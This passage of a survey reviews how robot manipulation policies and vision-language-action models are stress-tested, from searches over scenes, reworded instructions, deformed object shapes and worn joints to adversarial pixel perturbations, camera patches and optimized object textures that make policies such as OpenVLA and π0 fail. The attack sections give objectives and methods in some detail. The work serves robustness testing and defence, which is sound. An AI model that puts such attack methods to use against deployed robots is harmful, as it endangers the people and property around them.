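Q-DEG discards failed rollouts, which Zhao and colleagues list as a limitation, while *RoboCoEvo* (2026) uses them. An AI agent starts from a state in which the policy has failed, shifts the robot and objects slightly in the simulator, and runs a recovery program from each altered state. The policy then trains on these recoveries together with the original demonstrations. This can teach it to recover from mistakes that its own successful rollouts may never contain. The method requires a working recovery program, whereas Q-DEG needs only occasional successes.

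Zhao and colleagues also tested whether retraining in simulation helps a real robot, a Kinova JACO arm. They built simulated copies of two tasks, reaching for a bowl at the centre of the table and reaching for one next to a plate. They first fine-tuned π0.5 on 40 simulated demonstrations per task. Each search method then had 832 rollouts to find difficult scenes, and the policy trained for another 10,000 steps on the successful rollouts. The baseline policy got the same number of extra steps on the original demonstrations, so longer training can't explain the result.

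In 20 real trials per policy and task, the Q-DEG version reached the correct bowl more consistently than the others. The baseline often moved to the same empty spot to the upper right of the bowl, and the version trained on CMA-ES scenes often ended up to the lower right, which suggests that both had memorized positions.

The test was easier than the LIBERO tasks because the robot only had to move its gripper around the rim of the correct bowl within three minutes, without putting the bowl anywhere. With 20 trials, a measured success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The trials support the claim that varied simulated scenes can improve reaching on a real arm, but they don't test grasping or placing.

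### Training an agent to choose the changes

A tester can also train a second policy to make the first one fail. *RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) does this with reinforcement learning. In the simpler version, the agent applies changes from a fixed list, such as a black table or half the light, one after another until the robot fails. The agent receives a reward when the robot fails and a penalty when it succeeds, so it learns to favour the changes that cause failures. Its final probabilities of choosing each change rank the robot policy's weaknesses.

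The fuller version replaces most rollouts with predictions. Sagar and colleagues first run the robot policy in a limited set of scenes and record the outcomes. They then train a network to map the image and description of each scene to a point in a 512-dimensional space, so that scenes with the same outcome lie close together. The agent moves through this space, and the nearest recorded scene determines whether a step counts as a failure. The agent earns less reward for steps that land far from any recorded scene and for repeated choices.

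The search therefore needs little compute, but its results are predictions, so a tester still has to build the predicted scene and run the policy in it. Sagar and colleagues acknowledge that some points in the space don't correspond to any possible scene.

Sagar and colleagues tested the ranking on 500 pairs of scenes from robosuite, each with one success and one failure. The agent ranked 81% of pairs correctly on average across three tasks. Guessing would give 50%, and GPT-4o with five examples reached 54%. For changes that the agent hadn't seen in training, accuracy ranged from 61% to 80%.

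Fine-tuning a cube-lifting policy on the failures that the agent ranked highest raised its success rate from 67.9% to 92.8%. Fine-tuning on all known failures raised it to only 85.5%, despite using 9.0 GB of data instead of 1.3 GB. This is promising for choosing training data, but the result comes from one small policy on one of the easiest tasks.

### Searching for a natural instruction that fails

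A reworded instruction must still describe the same task, which is harder for a program to check than the distance between a bowl and a plate.

*Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language model to write the instructions. GPT-4o receives an image of the scene and a short description of the task, then proposes a list of instructions that a user might give. It does this five times, and the tester keeps the most varied list. After the robot policy has tried every instruction on that list, the tester includes the ones it failed as examples in the next request to GPT-4o.

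3D Diffuser Actor, a diffusion policy, had a 90% success rate on CALVIN, a benchmark whose training instructions come from people. Its success rate fell to 53% on instructions selected to make it fail, and to 67% when GPT-4o only rephrased the original instructions. The selected instructions also lowered the success rate of another model, GR-1.

The drops were larger in two other tests. 3D Diffuser Actor fell from 79% to 3% on RLBench, where the training instructions follow fixed templates, and OpenVLA fell from 76% to 31% when asked to pick up a Coke can. But in both tests Karnik and colleagues used GPT-4o's first proposals without any feedback from the robot, so the results are evidence that the policies were fragile but not that the search was effective.

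Some of the instructions are also questionable. One of the worst-performing instructions for a task called `push_into_drawer` is to identify the drawer and open it fully, so a robot that obeyed would fail the check. Others are reasonable requests that a policy should handle, such as gripping a drawer handle gently and pulling it "towards yourself".

### Different styles of wording

*Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies quality-diversity search to the wording of instructions. Its method, Q-DIG, has an archive with eight cells, one for each style that might confuse a policy. The styles include step-by-step directions, rare words, slang, unneeded adverbs and wordy phrasing. GPT-4o receives an instruction from the archive and an image of the scene, and rewrites the instruction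 in a chosen style. The policy attempts the new instruction several times, and GPT-4o then classifies which style it actually has.

Q-DIG doesn't look for the instruction that fails most often. If *p* is the success rate with an instruction, its score is

$$J = p\,(1-p)$$

This measure is highest when the policy succeeds half the time. Srikanth and colleagues chose it to avoid sentences so strange that the policy always fails. As with Q-DEG, the search therefore also misses ordinary sentences on which the policy always fails.

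They tested three VLAs on LIBERO-Goal because they found that the policies could solve LIBERO-Spatial from the images alone. The table gives success rates in percent before any fine-tuning on new wording. Each of the last three columns covers two instructions per task from the method in its heading. Every instruction gets 50 rollouts.

| Policy | Original wording | Simple rephrasing | Embodied Red Teaming | Q-DIG |
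|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.4 | 90.3 | 66.2 | 63.9 |
| π0.5 | 96.8 | 90.7 | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.0 | 28.2 | 18.1 | 33.7 |

Simple rephrasing lowered the success rates of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 only a little, while the two searches lowered them by about 30 percentage points. A fixed set of rewordings in LIBERO-Plus caused a similar loss for π0.5, whose success rate fell to 70.6% on the same suite. A search may therefore add little for π0.5 if the fixed rewordings are already unusual enough.

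Q-DIG's main advantage is that its instructions sound natural. In a study with 40 people, they ranked 1.67 out of three on average for sounding human, against 2.10 for simple rephrasing and 2.24 for Embodied Red Teaming. They also covered 97% of the eight styles on LIBERO, compared with about a third for the other methods, but Q-DIG was the only method that aimed for those styles.

Srikanth and colleagues then assigned the new wordings to existing demonstrations and fine-tuned the policies on them. The best source of wordings varied by policy. OpenVLA-OFT's average success rate over the original and unseen instructions rose from 76.9% to 82.1% with Q-DIG's wordings and to 87.3% with Embodied Red Teaming's. For π0.5, all three sources gave about 82%. GR00T N1.6 did best with Q-DIG, at 49.4%, but its success rate on the original instructions dropped from 77.0% to 64.8%.

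Simple rephrasing gave the most inconsistent results. It lowered OpenVLA-OFT's average on LIBERO-Goal to 55.8% but was the best of the three on five tasks in another simulator, SimplerEnv. Srikanth and colleagues suggest that the policy overfitted to irrelevant details of the text, but a single bad training run could also explain the drop.

On a real Kinova arm, Q-DIG tested four of its instructions for pushing a Coke can, ten times each. The policy succeeded 0, 8, 5 and 10 times, compared with 4, 7, 4 and 10 times in simulation. After fine-tuning on other Q-DIG wordings, the policy succeeded 7 times out of 10 on the worst instruction, up from 0.

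### Reinforcement learning over wording

An agent trained only to cause failures tends to settle on one attack, much as CMA-ES does. *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming* (Tong, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method that rewards failures in the simulator but keeps the generated instructions varied. These instructions lowered the average success rate of π0 and OpenVLA from 93.33% to 5.85%.

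This drop is far larger than Q-DIG's, but Tong and colleagues search for instructions on which the policy fails as often as possible, whereas Q-DIG searches for ones on which it fails about half the time. A success rate near 6% also makes it more important to check that people would still understand each instruction as describing the same task.

In *SABER*, Xiyang Wu and colleagues train an agent to make small edits to an existing instruction instead of writing a new one. The agent can change characters, words or longer passages within a fixed budget. Across six VLAs on LIBERO, its edits reduced task success by 20.6% and increased constraint violations by 33%.

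Developers can also search over wordings to help a policy. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) describes several methods that leave the policy unchanged and look for instructions that lead it to succeed. One of them, SARL, uses reinforcement learning to find prompts that steer a general-purpose policy to a given task.

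## Which physical changes break grasping, stacking and insertion?

If a bottle has a different neck, or the robot's shoulder joint has worn gears, the usual motion may fail even when the policy recognizes everything in the image. Rewording the instruction or moving the camera, by contrast, doesn't change the motion that solves the task. Researchers test for physical failures by changing the object's shape, weight or friction, or the way the arm carries out its commands.

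### Searching for a shape that fails

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* searches for small changes to an object's shape that make a policy fail. The search is black-box and uses only the policy's success rate in the simulator.

A simulated object is a *mesh*, a surface made of small triangles. The tester picks some corner points of the triangles as *handles*, which the search may move, and others as *anchors*, which stay fixed. On a USB plug, for instance, closely spaced anchors on the connector head keep the part that enters the socket almost unchanged.

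The tester can choose the handles by hand or let GPT-4o choose them. GPT-4o receives four views of the object with 25 numbered points, plus the points' coordinates, and proposes groups of points, such as the rim of a bowl. It then ranks the groups by whether similar objects exist in the real world and by how likely the change is to make the policy fail. It did poorly on parts such as USB connectors, so a person may have to choose the handles for those.

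Moving only the handles would leave spikes in the surface. The method therefore gives each triangle a 3-by-3 matrix, its *Jacobian*, which describes how the triangle stretches, shears and turns. It computes the positions of all corners from these matrices:

$$V^* = \arg\min_{V}\ \lVert LV - \nabla^{T} A J\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert K_a V - T_a\rVert^2$$

*V* contains the corner positions and *J* the matrices. *L*, ∇ and *A* depend only on the original mesh. The first term is small when the corners fit the matrices. The second term, weighted by λ, is small when the anchors selected by *K_a* stay at their positions *T_a*. Gradient descent adjusts *J* until the handles reach their targets. Neighbouring triangles share corners, so moving one handle bends the surrounding surface smoothly.

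The tester can also limit the average distance τ that the *M* handles move. If a proposed set of displacements *d* exceeds the limit, the method shrinks all of them by the same factor:

$$d_i \leftarrow d_i \cdot \min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}\lVert d_j\rVert}\right)$$

The search runs in Isaac Gym, NVIDIA's predecessor to Isaac Lab. Each round tries ten shapes, keeps those with the lowest success rates, copies them, and randomly shifts half the handles on each copy. Ten rounds take between half an hour and four hours on one GPU.

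### Grasps, plugs and drawers

The table gives the share of the original success rate that the policy lost on the worst shape found. For grasping, the arm had to lift each object with a grasp predicted by Contact-GraspNet and hold it while shaking it sideways. For insertion, *Geometric Red-Teaming* used two policies, one of which was state-based and trained with the reinforcement learning framework from *IndustReal* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2023). For the drawer, success means how far the policy opened it.

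| Task | Handles from GPT-4o | Handles chosen by hand | With a limit on displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping, 22 household objects | 76% | 63% | 58% (GPT-4o's handles) |
| Insertion, state-based | 67% | 74% | 61% (by hand) |
| Insertion, with a point cloud | 78% | 72% | 43% (by hand) |
| Opening a drawer | 62% | 99% | 45% (by hand) |

These are relative losses, and a household object needed an original success rate of only 25% to be included. The results also somewhat overstate how bad the worst of about 100 shapes is, because each grasping result comes from 64 trials and a shape can rank worst partly because its trials were unlucky.

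The search accounts for only a small part of the loss. When the researchers chose the handles at random and moved them without a search, Contact-GraspNet still lost 63% of its success on the worst shape. Adding the search raised the loss to 68%, and also using GPT-4o's handles raised it to 76%. So this grasp predictor is sensitive to many small changes in shape, and a tester with little computing time could find shapes that cause failures by random deformation.

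The state-based insertion policy receives the arm's joint angles, the gripper's pose and an estimate of the target's pose, but nothing about the plug's shape, so the changed shape can affect the policy only through contact. In one example, the deformed plug turned between the gripper's fingers when it touched the socket.

### Printed shapes and retrained policies

The researchers then 3D-printed two of the failing plugs and ran 40 trials with each on a real xArm 6. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of the policy for each failing shape, training it on both that shape and the original plug.

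| Plug | Simulation | Simulation, retrained | Real arm | Real arm, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 87.5% or 96% | 90% | 85% or 95% |
| Failing shape 1 | 25% | 87.8% | 22.5% | 90% |
| Failing shape 2 | 45% | 93.8% | 55% | 82.5% |

In the first row, the lower figure in each pair belongs to the policy retrained on shape 1. Retraining raised success on that shape by more than 60 percentage points in simulation but lowered success on the original plug from 96% to 87.5%. The paper's claim that retraining preserves the original performance holds for shape 2 but not quite for shape 1.

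The retrained policies also show that both plugs fit the socket, so the original policy failed at insertions that were physically possible. There is no such evidence for the drawer, where some of the 99% loss may come from shapes that no controller could pull open.

The real trials agree closely with the simulation, and a fall from 90% to 22.5% over 40 trials is too large to be chance. In 20 trials each on a real Franka arm, Contact-GraspNet's success rate fell from 80% to 30% on a deformed mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% on a deformed screwdriver. However, the researchers printed only four failing shapes in all. They also printed the plugs from the simplified convex pieces that the simulator used for collisions, which makes agreement more likely than it would be with an ordinary manufactured plug. They didn't report how a policy retrained on one shape performs on the other, so the gains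 may not extend to new shapes.

### Weight and friction in the grasp

A heavier object needs a firmer grip, but whether the extra weight causes a failure also depends on the policy. *PiHand* (2026) compares three ways of training a simulated multi-fingered robot hand. When objects were four times their usual weight, the paper's own method lost 12% of its success rate, while the two alternatives lost 53% and 67%. Changes in friction affected all three about equally. These results come from a single random seed.

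The effect of a physical change also depends on the task. *ManiDreams* (2026) varied the physics, observation noise and observation delay for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Picking up a cube was sensitive to delay but not to the physics. Pushing a cube was sensitive to friction and mass, as expected, since the cube slides along the table for the whole task. Kim's *ROBOGATE* looks for the combinations of friction and mass at which picking begins to fail.

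### Why insertion tolerates so little error

A tilted peg in a hole eventually touches both sides, with its lower tip on one side and the rim of the hole on the other. If the peg is in the hole to depth ℓ and tilted by an angle θ, the tip sits about ℓ tan θ further to one side than the part of the peg at the rim. The peg fits as long as

$$\ell\,\tan\theta \;\lesssim\; D - d$$

where *D* is the diameter of the hole and *d* that of the peg. At a depth of 25 mm, a tilt of one degree shifts the tip by 0.44 mm.

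*FORGE* (Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses a peg 8 mm wide in a hole 0.5 mm wider. At a depth of 25 mm, the peg would touch both sides of the hole when tilted by about 1.15 degrees. *Proprioception-Anchored Cross-Modal Pretraining for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Contact-Rich Assembly* (2026) uses a version of the Factory peg task with about 0.1 mm of clearance on each side, which would reduce the limit at the same depth to less than half a degree. Testers should check whether a paper measures clearance per side or on the diameter, because 0.5 mm per side leaves twice as much room as 0.5 mm on the diameter.

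Friction can make the contact worse. If the peg touches both sides near the top of the hole, friction at the two points can hold it in place however hard the arm pushes down. This *wedging* is possible when

$$\ell / d < \mu$$

where μ is the friction coefficient. The straight line between the two contact points is then flat enough for friction to balance the forces along it. With μ = 1, an 8 mm peg can wedge anywhere in the first 8 mm, and with μ = 0.3 only in the first 2.4 mm. Pushing harder doesn't free the peg, so the policy has to back out and straighten it.

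*FORGE-plus* (2026) deliberately causes such a wedge in Isaac Lab. Its insertion policy succeeds in about 68% of single attempts. In the wedged case, the system stopped when the contact force reached 16.1 N, below the 23.3 N at which the simulated part would have broken. A language model selected realignment of the part, and all nine recovery episodes succeeded within two or three attempts.

### How insertion policies cope with errors

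Isaac Lab includes assembly tasks based on a standard task board from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (*Isaac Lab*, 2025). There appears to be no published independent audit that tests the public Factory, FORGE, IndustReal and AutoMate policies under varying pose error, friction and outside forces. Most of the evidence comes from developers testing their own methods, often on a real arm.

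To insert the 8 mm peg, the policy has to bring the peg's centre to within 0.25 mm of the hole's centre. Noseworthy and colleagues gave their policy estimates of the hole's position that were wrong by up to 5 mm, so it had to find the hole by touch. It succeeded in 84% of 45 real trials. Without a training penalty for pressing too hard, success fell to 64% or 71%, depending on the controller's stiffness. In nut threading, the policy trained without the penalty always let the nut slip out of the gripper.

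It's less clear whether a policy needs to measure force. In the same *FORGE* experiment, a version without force readings did almost as well, at 82%, though it pressed harder. It may have learned to sense contact from the way the arm moved. But *InsertAnything* (2026) finds that force feedback improves real insertions when the reported hole position has a constant error. Its policies without force readings sometimes kept steering towards the wrong position.

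Bronars, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Precise Assembly*, show that a policy can insert pegs without a camera or force sensor, using only the arm's recent joint motion and the policy's past commands. It succeeded in 173 of 237 trials with real pegs (73%).

Two other studies tested policies with larger errors than those used in training. In *Play2Perfect* (2026), simulated assembly policies trained with position errors of 1 cm and angle errors of 5 degrees still tolerated somewhat larger errors. *AutoMate* (2024) started a real arm from a range of poses 1.5 times as wide as usual, and performance fell moderately.

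*Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies* (2025) raised the friction between a simulated wrench and nut from 0 to 1, which made the nut more likely to turn when the wrench touched it. A system that could back off and retry lost less performance than one that couldn't. *AutoMate* added noise to the real arm's controller, and success remained high in ten trials for each of five assemblies. Tests that suddenly push the arm or socket are harder to find.

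Training with varied friction and mass, a common remedy, didn't clearly help with the peg. The policy that Noseworthy and colleagues trained without such variation succeeded in 91% of real trials, compared with 84% for the full method. Each was tested in 45 trials, so the difference may be due to chance.

**New parts.** Bronars and colleagues also compared their blind policy in MuJoCo with one that used only a wrist camera. Both were nearly perfect on the kinds of parts they had trained on, but the blind policy did better with unfamiliar shapes and extreme sizes. The visual policy received small images of 64 by 64 pixels and no joint readings, so the comparison is weak evidence about VLAs, which usually receive both images and joint readings. On the real arm, the blind policy succeeded in 73% to 80% of trials with familiar kinds of pegs and 66% to 72% with three outside its training range.

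Tight insertion is also hard to simulate. In MuJoCo, Bronars and colleagues dropped a centred 16 mm peg into a hole with a 0.1 mm gap on each side. The peg stopped on the rim or jammed when they modelled the hole with any of the three usual automatic methods at default settings. It fell through cleanly when they built the hole from exact pieces. No policy could insert a peg into a hole blocked this way, so testers should drop a centred peg into the hole before running any policy.

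*Same Label, Different Interface* (2026) uses Isaac Lab's Factory peg task but warns that success there is not evidence of real insertion precision. Three nut-threading policies that the paper trained in the same way succeeded in 81%, 86% and 91% of episodes. A tester who compares separately trained policies could mistake a difference of this size for the effect of a perturbation.

### Stacking has few tests

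Stacking allows much larger position errors than insertion. In robosuite's Stack task, the upper cube doesn't tip as long as its centre is above the 5 cm cube below, so it can be off by up to 25 mm in each direction, a hundred times the 0.25 mm allowed for the 8 mm peg. But in a taller tower, the errors of several cubes can add up.

Few studies change the physics of a stacking task. The StackCube task in ManiSkill2 does not vary its objects, according to *Responsive Noise-Relaying Diffusion Policy* (2025), and the physics tests in *ManiDreams* cover picking and pushing but not stacking. Some stacking results in RoboTwin need careful interpretation because the physics solver can throw the bowls apart.

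How the gripper releases an object may matter more than exact placement. *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem* (2026) deployed a simulation-trained policy on a real Panda arm, which had to build a tower of three cubes and one of two. The policy released the last cube and left both towers standing in only five of ten runs. The simulated episodes had ended as soon as every cube was in place, even with the last one still in the gripper, so the policy had never learned the final release. It also typically released cubes 13 mm above their targets, which it had learned in a simulator where the gripper opens slowly. A cube that falls freely from that height lands at about 0.5 m/s. The gripper's opening speed would therefore be useful to vary in a stacking test.

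### Weak motors

The most detailed figures on stacking under stress come from Sagar and Senanayake, who leave the cubes unchanged and weaken the simulated motors. Their model gives each joint a capacity between 0 and 1 for heat, current and voltage. For heat, capacity falls in a straight line from 1 at 43 °C to 0.05 at 75 °C. The model averages each capacity over a group of joints and multiplies the three averages:

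$$q = \bar\rho_{\text{heat}} \cdot \bar\rho_{\text{current}} \cdot \bar\rho_{\text{voltage}}$$

It then multiplies the commanded motion by *q* and adds noise. With *q* = 0.5, the controller receives a command for half the intended movement. The gripper still opens and closes normally.

The table shows their success rates in percent, averaged over the policies tested on each task, 18 combinations in all. In Can, the robot puts a can in a bin. In Square, it fits a nut over a peg.

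| Task | Policies | Healthy motors | Heat | Current | Voltage | Moderate heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 5 | 97 | 49 | 27 | 43 | 92 |
| Stack | 3 | 92 | 35 | 8 | 15 | 82 |
| Can | 2 | 65 | 12 | 1 | 7 | 49 |
| Threading | 3 | 70 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 36 |
| Square | 5 | 51 | 6 | under 1 | 2 | 38 |

Success rates fell proportionally most on the tasks that need the most precision. The averages cover different policies, but a plain behaviour cloning network, trained separately for each task, shows the same pattern. Under heat, its success rate fell from 85% to 40% on Lift, from 85% to 33% on Stack and from 73% to 8% on Threading.

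ACT's success rate on Can fell from 90% to 15% under heat, though it still reached 85% under moderate heat alone. Adding current stress to moderate heat lowered it to 60%, and adding voltage stress as well lowered it to 0%. Because the capacities left by each fault multiply, three moderate faults can leave the arm with very little motion.

Some of these failures may not be due to the policy. When *q* is very small, even the largest command hardly moves the arm, so perhaps no controller could finish in time. Sagar and Senanayake also trained an adapter that reads the motors' temperature, current and voltage and corrects each command. It raised ACT's success rate on Can from 15% to 35% under heat, but the rate stayed at zero under electrical current stress.

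The capacity curves don't come from measurements of a real motor, so the percentages don't predict how a given robot will perform when hot. On a small real arm, a lifting policy succeeded in all 20 trials with cool motors, 15 of 20 with the shoulder above 50 °C, and 14 of 20 with the wrist hot too. With the adapter, it succeeded in 17 of 20 in both hot conditions. The real test confirms that heat can reduce success, but a difference of two or three trials is weak evidence that the adapter helps.

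### Friction, play and sag in the joints

Scaling a command treats the whole arm as equally weak, but wear can affect one joint and not another. Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Taming VLAs Under Robot Execution Errors*, model faults at each joint in a LIBERO-based benchmark called RoboStress. Their model includes four effects:

- Friction, which is strongest at low speed, so small corrections may not move the joint at all.
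- *Backlash*, or play in the gears. When the motor reverses, the arm stays still until the gap closes.
- Bending of the joint under load, with some overshoot when the load changes suddenly.
- An error in the torque that holds the arm up against gravity, for example because the robot is carrying an unknown weight.

The benchmark combines these effects into seven scenarios. Success rates are in percent, averaged over the 40 standard LIBERO tasks.

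| Scenario | What gets worse | π0.5 | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added faults | – | 97.0 | 91.1 |
| Heavy load | gravity error and bending, while holding an object | 44.1 | 42.3 |
| Temperature, friction | friction rises during the episode | 54.1 | 46.1 |
| Temperature, backlash | backlash rises during the episode | 83.4 | 75.5 |
| Worn gears | friction and backlash | 33.2 | 26.8 |
| Worn gears and bearings, all joints | friction, backlash and bending | 29.5 | 23.0 |
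| The same, three joints near the base | friction, backlash and bending | 43.9 | 34.5 |
| The same, elbow only | friction, backlash and bending | 55.6 | 43.9 |

When each effect was applied alone, π0 succeeded in 21% of episodes with the gravity error, 37% with friction, 68% with backlash and 74% with bending. These figures depend on the strength chosen for each effect. The gravity error was 20% to 40% of the torque needed to hold up the arm, depending on the joint. The backlash allowed about 0.75 degrees of play in either direction at the shoulder, enough to shift a gripper 60 cm from that joint by about 8 mm.

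The size of the motion error is a poor predictor of how much a policy's success rate falls. Lee and colleagues measured how far π0's executed motion differed from its commands. The difference was smallest with worn gears, at 39% of the commanded motion, yet π0 succeeded in only 27% of those episodes. With rising backlash, the difference was larger, at 46%, but π0 succeeded in 76% of episodes. A policy that gets new images can correct some kinds of error more easily than others.

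Training against artificial noise gave little protection. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned both models with random noise in the commands, and separately with small worst-case changes. Averaged over the seven scenarios, π0.5 rose from 49% to 51% with random noise and 50% with worst-case changes, while π0 fell from 42% to 40% and 39%, respectively. So a good result with random action noise is weak evidence that a policy can work on a worn robot.

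The paper's own method updates the policy while the robot runs, using the difference between commanded and measured motion. It raised the average to 57% for π0.5 and 44% for π0.

To check the heavy-load model, the researchers replayed a movement on a real AgileX Piper arm carrying a bowl with 1 kg of weights. With adjusted settings, the model matched the arm's deviations better than random noise did. This supports the model's form but doesn't show that the benchmark's settings match a typical robot.

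They also tested the policies on two Piper arms, one new and one a year old. π0.5 succeeded in 43% of episodes on both, so the year of use had no measured effect. Online updating raised the rates to 76% on the new arm and 74% on the old one, gains of more than 30 points, compared with 7.5 points in RoboStress. The benchmark may therefore omit some of the errors that matter most on these arms.

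## Can an attacker disrupt a policy through its camera or its instructions?

An attacker can design a change to the camera image or the instruction, called an *adversarial perturbation*, to have the largest possible effect on the policy's actions. A worn joint, by contrast, disturbs the arm in much the same way whatever the policy sees. Researchers first studied adversarial perturbations in image classifiers, where a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one.

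An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it causes one wrong answer, but a policy controls the arm for ten seconds or more and gets new images every few actions. If a perturbation pushes the gripper a centimetre off course and then loses its effect, the policy can use later images to correct the error. To make the task fail, the perturbation has to keep working while the arm, the objects and the wrist camera move, or cause an error that the policy can't undo, such as knocking over a bowl.

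The direction of the errors matters too. An error of 2 mm in each command adds up to 20 cm over 100 commands if it always points the same way, but typically to only about 2 cm if it points left or right at random. Unlike a classifier, a policy may also fail without further interference once the arm has drifted into a position that the demonstrations don't cover.

### What the attacker optimizes

Ideally, the attacker would maximize the failure rate itself, but LIBERO's success check provides no gradient. Many attacks therefore maximize a substitute, the change in the policy's actions:

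$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, d\bigl(\pi(o_t \oplus \delta,\ \ell),\ \pi(o_t,\ \ell)\bigr)\right]$$

Here *o_t* is the observation at step *t*, ℓ is the instruction, and *o_t* ⊕ δ is the observation after the attacker applies the change δ. The function *d* measures the distance between two actions, and the weights *w_t* can emphasize important moments such as the grasp. The set Δ contains the changes the attacker can make, such as small changes to every pixel or changes to the colours of only one bowl. For an attack on the instruction, δ changes ℓ instead of *o_t*.

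This is an *untargeted* attack, because any wrong action will do. In a *targeted* attack, the attacker chooses an action $a_t^{*}$ for each step and brings the policy as close to it as possible:

$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, d\bigl(\pi(o_t \oplus \delta,\ \ell),\ a_t^{*}\bigr)\right]$$

A high rate of failed tasks is therefore not enough to show that a targeted attack worked.

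### Changing every pixel

Patil and colleagues give the attacker the policy's weights and let it change each pixel by up to 6.25% of the brightness range. They attack the five imitation methods described earlier on the simulated tasks Lift, Can, Square and Push-T. In Push-T, the robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target position.

The experiments use two kinds of attack. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) computes a new pattern for every observation by repeatedly taking a small step along the gradient and clipping the result to the allowed range. A *universal perturbation* is a single pattern that the attacker computes in advance and adds to every image. The table shows success rates in percent.

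| Method | Lift, no attack | Lift, PGD | Lift, universal | Push-T, no attack | Push-T, PGD | Push-T, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 100 | 48 | 0 | 74 | 8 | 10 |
| LSTM-GMM | 100 | 0 | 0 | 66 | 0 | 9 |
| Implicit behaviour cloning | 95 | 21 | 64 | 68 | 38 | 14 |
| Diffusion Policy | 100 | 25 | 0 | 88 | 23 | 14 |
| VQ-BET | 100 | 8 | 0 | 72 | 10 | 8 |

Random noise of a similar size left success on Lift at 80% to 100%, so the damage comes from the perturbation's pattern, not its size. On Can and Square, the universal perturbation lowered every method's success rate to 4% or less, although implicit behaviour cloning rarely succeeded on those tasks even without an attack. The other results for implicit behaviour cloning are also uncertain. In a second comparison under attack, it scored 85% on Lift and 63% on Push-T.

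For three methods on Lift, one fixed pattern did more damage than PGD, which computes a new pattern for every observation. PGD should in principle be stronger, since it could produce the fixed pattern every time. But it maximizes only the error of the current action, and errors in changing directions may partly cancel. A fixed pattern may keep pushing the arm the same way. PGD may also have been poorly optimized.

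**Transfer.** An attacker who doesn't have a policy's weights can compute a perturbation on another policy and hope it *transfers* to the target. On Push-T, universal perturbations from any of the five methods lowered the other methods' success rates to between 8% and 47%, except for Diffusion Policy, which still succeeded 61% to 80% of the time. On Lift, a perturbation made for plain behaviour cloning reduced LSTM-GMM's success rate to zero but had little effect on the other three methods. All five policies used the same type of image network, ResNet-18, which may have helped the perturbations transfer. With the larger ResNet-50, the same perturbations still lowered success on Push-T to between 20% and 54%.

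Patil and colleagues call Diffusion Policy the most robust of the five. Most of the transfer results support this, but the direct universal attack lowered its success rate to zero on Lift, Can and Square. It withstood the universal perturbation on Lift better when it executed more actions per query. The researchers suspect this is because the policy then sees fewer altered images.

### A patch in the camera's view

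A *patch* changes only a small part of the image, but it can change that part completely. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (ICCV 2025), Wang, Han and colleagues optimized patches against VLAs including OpenVLA. One objective maximizes the difference between the policy's action and the correct one, another turns the gripper's movement away from its correct direction, and a third, targeted objective makes the policy output action values the attacker chooses. In simulation, the patches reduced task success by up to 100%.

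Many such attacks paste the patch into the digital image, which still requires control of the camera feed. A printed patch on the table would shrink, tilt and disappear behind the arm in the camera's view. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, a comparison patch caused failure in 100% of episodes under its original conditions, but in only 67% when the camera angle changed and 63% when the object was rotated.

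### The texture of an object

An attacker can disrupt a policy by altering an object's surface, without access to the camera feed. In *Tex3D*, Chen and colleagues optimize the colours of the object the robot has to handle and leave its shape unchanged. MuJoCo doesn't provide the gradients they need for this, so they use NVIDIA's Nvdiffrast as a second renderer.

At each step, MuJoCo simulates the physics and renders the whole scene. It passes the object's pose, the camera's position and the lighting to Nvdiffrast, which draws only the object. The method pastes this drawing over the object in MuJoCo's image and gives the combined image to the policy. The gradient can then flow from the action back through the policy and the pasted pixels to the object's colours. With ordinary textures, the combined image raised OpenVLA's failure rate by at most 1.2 percentage points, so errors in the pasting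 don't explain the attack's effect.

The attack also gives more weight to moments when the scene changes quickly. In one example episode, the grasp had a weight of 0.90, compared with 0.20 at the start. Against OpenVLA, this weighting raised the failure rate to 88%, from 82% with equal weights.

The next table gives failure rates in percent, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. The "one frame" column reports results for an untargeted texture optimized on a single image.

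| Policy | Normal texture | Random noise | One frame | Full method, untargeted | Full method, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1 | 31.1 | 69.0 | 88.1 | 90.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 6.5 | 63.5 | 76.0 | 79.3 |
| π0 | 4.6 | 10.7 | 52.6 | 71.8 | 73.3 |
| π0.5 | 2.8 | 7.4 | 45.4 | 69.3 | 71.2 |

Optimizing over the whole trajectory helped most against π0.5, where it added 24 points to the effect of a single frame. The failure rates in the last column don't show that the gripper went where the attacker wanted. Chen and colleagues also report that the policies' actions were close to the ones the attacker chose, but the distance would also be small if the chosen action resembled the normal one.

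It's less clear that these textures transfer between different kinds of VLA. Chen and colleagues report that textures made for OpenVLA caused π0 to fail in 35% to 44% of episodes, depending on the suite. In *RefCloth*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used the released *Tex3D* code to make a bowl texture for OpenVLA-OFT and found that it had almost no effect on other models. π0 succeeded in 151 of 160 episodes with this bowl and 154 with a bowl processed the same way but without an adversarial pattern. For π0.5, the figures were 158 and 159. This is not an exact replication, because the source model and probably the target checkpoints differed. It also doesn't test the attacks made directly on π0 and π0.5.

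### A ball on the table

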